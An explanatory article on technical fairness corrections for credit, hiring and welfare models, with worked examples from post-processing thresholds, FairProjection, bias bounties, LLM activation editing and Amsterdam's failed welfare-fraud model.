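For a lender with a few thousand records and a simple model, computing time hardly matters, and the reductions method seems the best default because it checks its own result and works with almost any learning algorithm. Evolving weights takes more computation than you might expect from the 1,000 evaluations, since Saini and colleagues trained ten models to score each candidate. For a large neural network, even a second training run may take too much computation. Adversarial debiasing is then more attractive, if the engineers can tolerate some failed attempts.

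All of these methods require each person's group in the training data, so a lender that doesn't record the trait can't apply them as described. They don't require the trait to assess a new applicant, which helps where the law forbids using it in decisions. The organisation also has to be able to train the model, so a bank that buys its scores can't use these methods.

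## Correcting a model after training

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) showed another way to reach equalized odds, which a lender can use when it can't retrain its model. The method randomly overrides some of the model's decisions, at rates that differ by group. The lender needs only the counts of past decisions and outcomes in each group to calculate those rates. It then applies them to a new applicant using the model's output and the applicant's group.

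### Finding a point both groups can reach

Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 30% and a true positive rate of 80% for group A, and rates of 10% and 60% for group B. On a chart with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, group A is at (30, 80) and group B is at (10, 60). Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point.

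Overriding the model's decisions changes a group's position on the chart. If the lender refuses a random half of the people in A whom the model approved, both of A's rates halve, and A moves from (30, 80) to (15, 40). Refusing all of them moves A to (0, 0). Approving a random half of the people the model refused moves A halfway towards (100, 100), to (65, 90). Reversing every decision moves A to (70, 20), where defaulters are approved more often than repayers. By combining these overrides, the lender can move A anywhere in the four-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (30, 80), (100, 100) and (70, 20), but nowhere outside it. The corresponding area for B has corners at (0, 0), (10, 60), (100, 100) and (90, 40).

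The best shared point is where the upper edges of the two areas cross:

A's edge, from (0, 0) to (30, 80): TPR = 8/3 × FPR

B's edge, from (10, 60) to (100, 100): TPR = 60% + 4/9 × (FPR − 10%)

They cross at an FPR of 25% and a TPR of 66.7%. Moving to a stricter shared point would exclude about 11 repayers for every 6 defaulters, and moving to a looser one would add 6 defaulters for every 2 repayers. To reach the crossing, the lender keeps five in six of the model's approvals in A. In B, it keeps all of them and also approves one in six of the people the model refused.

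| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 240 | 200 | 60 | 67 |
| Defaulters approved | 90 | 75 | 30 | 75 |
| Correct decisions | 450 | 425 | 330 | 292 |

Accuracy falls from 78% to 71.7%. Forty repayers in A lose their loans, while only about seven repayers in B gain one, along with 45 defaulters.

### Levelling down

Equal opportunity is less demanding than equalized odds. The most accurate way to reach it by random overrides gives both groups a TPR of 60%. The lender refuses a random quarter of the people in A whom the model approved and changes nothing in B. Accuracy is 74.25%, higher than under equalized odds, but the method levels down, because 60 people in A who would have repaid are now refused loans.

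The procedure does this because helping B would reduce accuracy more. Raising B's rate to 80% would mean approving half of the 310 people in B whom the model refused. That would add 20 repayers and 135 defaulters and cut accuracy to 66.5%.

Levelling down is easier to defend when loans are scarce, because a loan refused to someone in group A could go to someone in group B, although the correction itself doesn't transfer it. Levelling down is harder to defend when a positive decision is a burden. For example, a welfare office could equalise its false positive rates by investigating more innocent people in the group it had mostly left alone.

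One remedy is to stop measuring fairness by the gap between the two groups' TPRs. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, also consider fairness scores based on other ideas of justice, such as the welfare of the worst-off group. If the lender's fairness score were the lower of the two TPRs, refusing people in A would leave it at 60%, so the lender would have no reason to refuse them.

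### Using the score instead of a coin

Random approval is wasteful because only 13% of the people the model refused in B would repay, and the risk score partly predicts which ones. Suppose the 50 highest-scoring people among those refused include 20 repayers and 30 defaulters. If the lender lowers B's threshold just far enough to approve these 50, B moves to (20, 80) and has the same TPR as A.

| Way to reach equal opportunity | Shared TPR | Accuracy |
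|---|---|---|
| Refuse people in A at random | 60% | 74.25% |
| Approve people in B at random | 80% | 66.5% |
| Lower B's threshold | 80% | 77% |

Achieving equal opportunity therefore lowers accuracy by one point, and nobody in A loses a loan. Discarding the score was largely what caused the levelling down.

Equalized odds is still hard to achieve. As the lender lowers a group's threshold, the group's point traces a curve from (0, 0) to (100, 100), known as a ROC curve. Without randomness, two groups can share a point only where their curves cross, and they may not cross anywhere useful. In this example, B is now at (20, 80) while A is still at (30, 80). If A's scores can't separate its applicants any better, the lender has to make B's decisions worse. It could ignore the score for one in six of B's applicants and approve 80% of those at random, which would give loans to 30 more defaulters.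 Accuracy would then be 74%, still better than the 71.7% from overriding yes-or-no decisions.

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equalized odds means classifying everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify. They tested the fairness definitions on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups and a hypothetical lender that profits from lending to people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Their benchmark is the profit the lender would make if it set each group's threshold only to maximize profit.

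| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black non-defaulters were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian non-defaulters. Hardt and colleagues see the lost profit as a useful incentive, because the lender can recover some of it by predicting better for the groups it currently predicts badly. This argument is reasonable, but borrowers lose something too, since equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters of every race in their data.

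### How thresholds compare with fairer training

Hundreds of papers have reported that methods that consider fairness during training outperform methods that adjust thresholds afterwards. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two errors confounded many of these comparisons.

The first error is to compare methods built on different underlying models, because a fairness method may win only by starting from a better predictor. The second is to compare a method that leaves a small gap with a correction that leaves none. In the lender example, allowing a gap of five points in each rate raises the accuracy of the random-override correction from 71.7% to 73.25%. A competitor with a five-point gap and 73% accuracy would therefore look better than the exact correction, even though the random-override correction is more accurate when allowed the same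 gap.

Their remedy for the first error is "unprocessing". They take a model trained to be fair and reset its group thresholds to maximise accuracy, with no fairness limit. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's scores are, which lets researchers compare it with a model trained in the ordinary way. For the second error, they worked out how to choose thresholds for any permitted gap, not only a gap of zero.

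They trained 11,000 models on 6 datasets, in 11 evaluation scenarios. Five datasets came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with tasks such as predicting income or employment, and the sixth came from a survey of medical spending. For each census dataset they trained 1,000 models, using four kinds of learning algorithm alone and in combination with five fairness methods, including reductions and learned fair representations. Then they unprocessed all 1,000, picked the most accurate, and adjusted its thresholds to every permitted gap. In every scenario this model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within statistical error.

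This strong evidence changes the advice for lenders that are allowed to use group membership in their decisions. They should first build the best predictor they can, then set thresholds. Reductions remain attractive for lenders that are not allowed to use it. Fairness methods can also produce good predictors. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from one of these methods. Some of that advantage may come from extra computation, since one version of reductions took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

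The study covers only equal error rates, methods with usable public code, and tabular data (rows and columns rather than images or text). There is some theoretical reason to expect the result on tabular data, where standard algorithms may already predict about as well as the features permit. Hardt and colleagues had proved that if no mistake has a loss above 1, the expected loss of the corrected decisions exceeds the minimum possible under equalized odds by at most 2√2 times *d*, where *d* is the largest difference, in any group and at any threshold, between the score's TPR or FPR and that of an ideal score.

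### When thresholds fail

Correction after training can fail when the model's output leaves out useful information. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed a case in which half of all people have the outcome, group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, and one other feature matches it 90% of the time. (Their version works for a range of percentages.) The most accurate yes-or-no model uses only group membership. Its output then contains no information beyond the group, so the only way to equalise the error rates is to treat everyone alike, which is right 50% of the time. A model that used only the other feature would satisfy equalized odds and be right 90% of the time.

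A score that estimates probabilities avoids this problem. In the group that usually has the outcome, it gives people about a 99% or a 68% chance of it, depending on the feature. In the other group, it gives them 32% or 1%. Thresholds of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second recover the feature exactly. But Woodworth and colleagues also show that probability estimates fail if the model has to be so simple that it can use only one of the two inputs. They recommend limiting the gap during training and then using fresh data to correct what remains. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of such cases in their datasets, though a lender with a very simple scorecard has more reason to worry.

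Wilms and Heitz prove that, for a wide range of fairness scores, every rule on the fairness–accuracy frontier applies a threshold to each group's probabilities, whatever method produced the rule. Under demographic parity, for example, suppose a lender approves someone in B with a 30% chance of repaying and refuses someone in B with a 60% chance. Swapping the two decisions keeps B's selection rate the same and increases the repayments the lender expects. No such swap is available only when the lender uses a threshold within each group. The proof applies to one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't cover equalized odds.

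The most profitable rule that meets a fairness constraint can be perverse. In one simulated population, the fairness score counted a loan as a benefit to a borrower who repaid and an equal harm to one who defaulted. The most profitable way to make average benefits nearly equal across groups was to approve people in one group below a threshold and refuse those above it. A lender should inspect the rule an optimiser has found before using it.

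Wilms and Heitz also compared thresholds with an in-processing method on census income data. The thresholds gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the gap in selection rates. The in-processing method was never given the protected trait, but when constrained to a gap of five points, it still came close to applying a lower threshold to one group and a higher one to the other. It had presumably inferred the trait from proxies. They note that this is one example, but their theorem gives a reason to expect more.

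### Knowing and using the group

Group-specific thresholds treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Many people object to that in principle, and the law may forbid it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans different cut-off scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which is a serious obstacle if a hiring model counts as such a test. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination against loan applicants on grounds including race and sex, and a separate threshold for women is hard to reconcile with that ban.

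The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that they delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This condition suits a one-off change to the training better than a correction that needs each new applicant's sensitive data. Later amendments and court rulings may affect these rules, so a lender would need current legal advice before relying on any of them.

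The in-processing result makes the legal distinction look rather strange. Wilms and Heitz ask whether, if explicit group thresholds are unlawful, a model that reaches nearly the same decisions without seeing the group is unlawful too. Banning only the thresholds would favour the method that is harder to inspect.

Even where the law permits the correction, the lender may not know each applicant's group. It can train a second model to predict the group, but the predictions may be wrong. Applicants may also be willing to disclose their group only in a form that protects their privacy, which makes individual records unreliable. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) shows that applying the ordinary correction to such records doesn't guarantee equalized odds for the true groups, and it adapts the calculation so that it does.

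### More than two possible outcomes

Thresholds suit yes-or-no decisions, but a model that assigns one of five exam grades gives each student five probabilities, so there is no single cut-off to move. Flavio Calmon's group at Harvard developed a correction for this problem with FAI funding. *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) calls the method FairProjection. It searches for the probabilities closest to the model's own that keep the gaps between groups within a permitted size. This is called an "information projection" because the measure of closeness comes from information theory.

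The solution turns out to be simple. The method multiplies each probability by a factor:

new probability = old probability × factor

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 50% chance of paying on time, 30% of paying late and 20% of defaulting. Multiplying these probabilities by factors of 1.2, 1 and 0.5 changes them to 60%, 30% and 10%. The factors depend on the applicant's known or estimated group and on a set of penalties like those in the reductions method. Here, though, the penalties adjust the model's outputs, so the lender doesn't have to retrain it.

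On records of about 1.4 million Brazilian students, with exam results split into two classes, FairProjection took under 12 minutes including training, while reductions took 224. On a smaller US education dataset, FairProjection cut the average gap in TPR and FPR from 17 points to 4 and lost less than one point of accuracy. The original equalized-odds correction lost about four points of accuracy on the same dataset, but it required exact equality and used only yes-or-no decisions, so this is partly the kind of comparison that Cruz and Hardt warn about.

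When exam results were divided into five classes, FairProjection also reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy, although the starting model was right only 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Alghamdi and colleagues expect performance to suffer as the number of groups and classes grows, because there is less data for each combination of group and class.

### Editing a language model from the inside

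Employers now use large language models to screen job applications, and the obvious way to correct a model is to tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tested this approach in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave models 111 real CVs from information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

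In a bare version of the task, the warnings kept the racial gap in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men in every model where they arose. Removing the diversity-related phrases from one company's description made little difference.

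Asking for written reasoning was not a reliable fix either. It removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the employer was selective. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs where one model changed its decision when the demographic signal changed.

Their alternative edits the numbers inside the model while it runs. At each layer, the model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for text about white people and for text about Black people, and took the difference, with some rescaling, as a direction *u* that stands for race. They did the same for gender. The edit then moves every list *v* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction:

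new *v* = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*) *u*

For example, if the two groups average 1 and 3 along *u*, the edit sets everyone's value to 2 and leaves the other directions unchanged. The edit is the same for every candidate, so the employer doesn't need to know anyone's group, which avoids one of the main objections to thresholds.

On four open models, the edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the CV gave no name but mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black college, even though the directions came from a separate set of artificial examples. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the models and by 3.7 points for the smallest.

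An employer that rents a model through a vendor's interface usually can't edit its internals, so this remedy is mainly for open models. The tests covered only two races and two genders, and mostly left out job descriptions. They measured whether changing the name on a CV changed the decision. A model could pass that test and still miss more good candidates in one group than in another, for instance because it undervalues experience more common in that group.

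## Checking who gains, who loses and whether the effect lasts

When the lender lowered group B's threshold, it approved 50 more people, 20 of them repayers and 30 defaulters, and accuracy fell from 78% to 77%. This measured loss could be wrong if the repayment records contain errors. Suppose 10 of the 30 recorded defaulters had actually repaid, but a clerk entered their payments incorrectly. Then the original model's true accuracy was 77%, because 10 of the refusals counted as correct were mistakes, and lowering the threshold raised it to 78%.

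Errors in the records can also hide a loss of accuracy. If 10 of the 20 recorded repayers had really defaulted, the true loss would be three points. So a lender that doubts its labels should recheck a sample of them in both groups before deciding whether the loss from fairness is too large. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) cites theoretical work in which a fairness constraint raises accuracy because it undoes some of the bias in the training data. But this gain appears only when the test data are cleaner than the training data, and few lenders have such test data.

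Even the measured loss of accuracy can be small. Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani (2021) studied programmes with limited places in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. They adjusted the selection after training to bring the groups' true positive rates closer together. Fairness improved substantially in every setting, and accuracy barely fell. One likely reason is that the number of places was fixed, so the correction mostly swapped people near the cut-off, whose scores were similar. Larger corrections can still be expensive, as the lender's random overrides were.

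### Who pays for a smaller gap

Accuracy can stay the same while one group gains and another loses. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked the groups separately. They tested eight mitigation methods, including reweighing, adversarial debiasing and the equalized-odds correction, on five datasets covering income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing and healthcare. Combining the datasets with four kinds of model gave 32 tasks with one protected trait and 12 with two. They ran each method 20 times on each task and counted only statistically significant changes.

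Eight methods on the 32 single-trait tasks make 256 cases:

| Significant change | Group with the better outcomes originally | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate rose | 19 | 164 |
| Selection rate fell | 133 | 8 |
| True positive rate rose | 19 | 142 |
| True positive rate fell | 130 | 11 |
| False positive rate rose | 17 | 156 |
| False positive rate fell | 117 | 7 |

The better-off group's selection rate fell in 133 of the 256 cases (52%), and the other group's rose in 164 (64%). Because those counts add up to 41 more than the total, both changes must have happened together in at least 41 cases, and at most 133. We can't tell from the counts how often the gap narrowed only because the better-off group lost, but it was at most 92 cases, the number in which the other group's rate didn't significantly rise.

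Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum, in contrast to the levelling down that earlier studies found in image and language tasks. But the gains and losses don't have to be equal. On average, the equalized-odds correction lowered the better-off group's true positive rate by about four points and raised the other group's by two and a half. Chen and colleagues also treat a higher false positive rate as a benefit, because more people get the favourable decision. I expect many borrowers would disagree, since here a higher rate means more loans to people who will default.

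They then applied MirrorFair, one of the newer methods, only to the worse-off group and kept the original model for everyone else. The worse-off group gained without any loss to the other group, and accuracy was about the same as when they applied MirrorFair to everyone. The overall selection rate was about one percentage point higher. A lender with spare money could accept that more easily than an employer with ten vacancies. Both would also have to treat applicants differently by group, which carries the same legal risks as separate thresholds.

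### Merging in better models

Aaron Roth and Michael Kearns at the University of Pennsylvania received an FAI award of $392,992 for "Breaking the tradeoff barrier in algorithmic fairness". The Amazon Science summary criticises the usual approach, in which protecting another group lowers accuracy and so sets people's interests against each other. The bias-bounty algorithm that Roth and Kearns published with Ira Globus-Harris also aims to avoid this tradeoff, but the paper's acknowledgements don't mention an NSF grant, so it is unclear whether the award paid for the work.

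A bias bounty rewards outsiders for finding groups that a model serves badly, much as software companies reward people who find security flaws. In this version, participants must also submit a better model for the group. Otherwise the organisation couldn't distinguish a neglected group from one that nobody can predict well, such as people in blurry photographs. The algorithm works like this:

1. The lender lets participants examine its model and training data, but keeps other records back for testing.
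2. A participant submits a rule that picks out a group, and a model for that group.
3. On the test records, the lender multiplies the group's share of all applicants by the reduction in its error rate. It accepts the submission if the product reaches a set minimum.
4. The lender uses the new model for anyone who fits the rule and the old one for everyone else.
5. The lender rechecks the groups from earlier rounds. If the update has harmed one of them by at least the same minimum, the lender returns that group to the earlier version that served it best. It repeats this check after each repair.

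Suppose 100 of the lender's applicants, or 10%, are self-employed. The current model is wrong about 30 of them, and a submitted model is wrong about 15. Multiplying the group's share of applicants by the drop in its error rate gives 10% × 15 points, or 1.5 points. If the lender requires at least one point, it accepts the submission, and the model's overall accuracy rises from 78% to 79.5%. Every update removes at least one point of error, and the original model had only 22 points, so there can be at most 22 updates, including repairs. If the lender pays in proportion to the improvement, it can also limit the total bill in advance.

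The promise that no group ends up worse off still allows a small group's error rate to rise. The self-employed are a tenth of the applicants, so with a one-point minimum their error rate could rise by almost ten points before the lender had to make a repair. A lower minimum protects small groups better but needs more test records. Halving the minimum multiplies the number of records that the proof requires by eight. With a one-point minimum, the proof requires hundreds of millions of records for a thousand submissions, although this is a worst-case figure and fewer are usually enough in practice.

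The method doesn't protect groups that nobody has submitted. In an experiment on incomes in Oregon, the error rate for a group including Native Americans and Pacific Islanders rose considerably when the algorithm added models for young and middle-aged people. The method also aims for fewer errors in each group rather than equal error rates. For example, an update to a lender's model could reduce errors among self-employed applicants just by refusing more people who would default, which wouldn't help applicants who would repay but were already being turned away.

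Biased labels are a problem here too, because a model that copies the bias more closely will look like an improvement. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct an unrepresentative sample or supply missing features. But if many participants fail to improve predictions for a group, that is some evidence that the lender needs better data about that group.

The practical results are modest so far. In a trial with 83 students, one of the most successful teams cut the error rate from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 updates. Its first two updates, a new model for men and another for women, together replaced the original model for everyone and already cut the error rate to 17.0%. In *Diversified Ensembling*, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024) ran a larger contest in which 139 students predicted incomes in the southern United States. Eleven teams contributed 20 accepted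 updates, and the merged model's squared error was about 0.01% lower than that of the best team's model.

Few organisations have tried bias bounties. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found five programmes in a search in late 2024, all short contests run by US organisations. Twitter's 2021 contest gave more points for harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, which studies harms from AI, objected that this discourages people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. The algorithm has the same drawback, because it multiplies each improvement by the size of the group.

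### Amsterdam's welfare model

A correction can work in testing and still fail in use. The city of Amsterdam found this with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Being selected is a burden because investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. In more than half of cases, they find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of applications with real problems.

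The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as assets and previous benefits but leaving out gender, nationality and age. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project, but an advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates urged the city to abandon it. The council considered the model disproportionate given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

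According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first model was harder on people without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged for investigation) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Precision | 66.67% | 60.40% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

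The city chose to equalise the last measure, the false positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure made the problem look smaller. The groups' false positive shares differed by only four points, but among people whose applications didn't warrant investigation, the rates of wrongful flagging differed by 18 points. The table's figures imply that 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants didn't warrant investigation. A smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants could therefore be wrongly flagged, which kept their false positive share down.

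The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city reweighed the training data to remove the link between nationality and past findings that an application warranted investigation. In tests, the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. But the gap in precision grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't checked.

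In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and the bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch ones. The model was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the first model had been biased against men. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city ended the project in November, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still included the claim of more equal treatment after an update in September 2025.

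### Why the bias may have reversed

The labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that they involved subjective judgement, so the first model could have learned any prejudice in them against non-Dutch applicants. But biased labels alone don't explain the reversal well, because reweighing didn't change the labels.

The training data also differed from real applications. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. This probably explains why the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold could easily have solved that problem, but considers the new bias harder to explain. Reweighing guarantees balance only in the training data, so the correction may have been too strong for the people who applied. This seems plausible to me, but the published results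 don't establish it.

Chance is another possibility. The first model's published percentages are consistent with it flagging 61 of the 139 non-Dutch applicants who didn't warrant investigation and 120 of the 464 such Dutch applicants. If these counts are right, chance would produce a gap in false positive rates this large less than once in 10,000 samples. The gap in the city's chosen measure, between 61 of 345 non-Dutch applicants and 120 of 876 Dutch ones, is less certain, since chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 13.

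The pilot's total number of applications and the 22% difference between women and men aren't enough to rule out chance. Suppose there were 800 women and 800 men. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, it would do so about one time in 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 2.2 percentage points, the city would have needed about 3,200 women and 3,200 men, four times the size of the pilot. Checking several traits at once also makes a false alarm more likely.

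### Returning to human judgement

Amsterdam had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. The city has now gone back to relying on caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

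Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that returning to a biased process is also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and improve the model, although he accepted that the city couldn't say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating.

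Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the project was wrong from the start because nobody can reliably predict citizens' behaviour from past data. He also warned that balancing the results by nationality could leave a smaller group, such as migrant women, worse off. He would rather the city looked for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the advisory council, agrees that the human process discriminates, but she doesn't see that as a reason to add a model.

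Chen's question is a good one, but after the pilot's results the city had little benefit to weigh against the risk.

### Replacing established methods with language models

Some researchers have proposed using large language models for decisions like these. The user describes an applicant in words, adds past cases as examples, and asks the model for a prediction. To reduce bias, the user might choose equal numbers of examples from each group, or search for a set of examples that gives fairer predictions.

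Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight such methods with eight established ones, including adversarial debiasing and the equalized-odds correction. They used data on income, reoffending and credit default, with two protected traits for each. The established methods used four kinds of conventional model and the full training data. The language-model methods used GPT-4o-mini, with 16 examples in each prompt. These are the average results on four of the six tasks:

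| Task | Accuracy: established | Accuracy: language model | TPR gap: established | TPR gap: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 83.4% | 78.5% | 9.3 points | 10.3 points |
| Reoffending, by sex | 64.4% | 61.4% | 9.2 points | 13.1 points |
| Reoffending, by race | 64.0% | 59.0% | 9.5 points | 49.1 points |
| Credit default, by sex | 81.0% | 66.9% | 0.7 points | 4.6 points |

Across all six tasks, the established methods had 11% higher accuracy and a 60% smaller gap in true positive rates. They were significantly better in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 comparisons of predictive performance.

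Some established methods also had poor results that the averages don't show. When income predictions were compared by sex, a conventional model without mitigation had a gap of 9.6 points in true positive rates, so the eight methods barely reduced it on average. Adversarial debiasing increased it to 21.8 points while reducing the gap in selection rates from 18.1 points to 4.8. Whichever method an organisation uses, it still has to check the measure it cares about.

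Li and colleagues repeated the income tests with GPT-5 and three other more advanced models. The established methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Newer language models have come out since and may do better.

Earlier studies had reported more promising results for language models, but they used test sets with equal numbers from each group and outcome. When Li and colleagues switched from such test sets to samples with natural proportions, the gap in selection rates more than doubled and the gap in true positive rates grew by half. Amsterdam's experience is another reason to test a system on the population it will be used on.

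Li and colleagues also trained the language models on the full training data, since giving them only 16 examples might seem to put them at a disadvantage. The models improved a lot, but they were not significantly fairer than the established methods in any comparison, and they predicted better in only 37.5% of comparisons. An organisation that makes decisions from tables of data therefore has little reason to replace a working conventional model and its mitigation method with a language model. It might do better to have a language model write the code for training and testing conventional models, though these experiments didn't cover that use.
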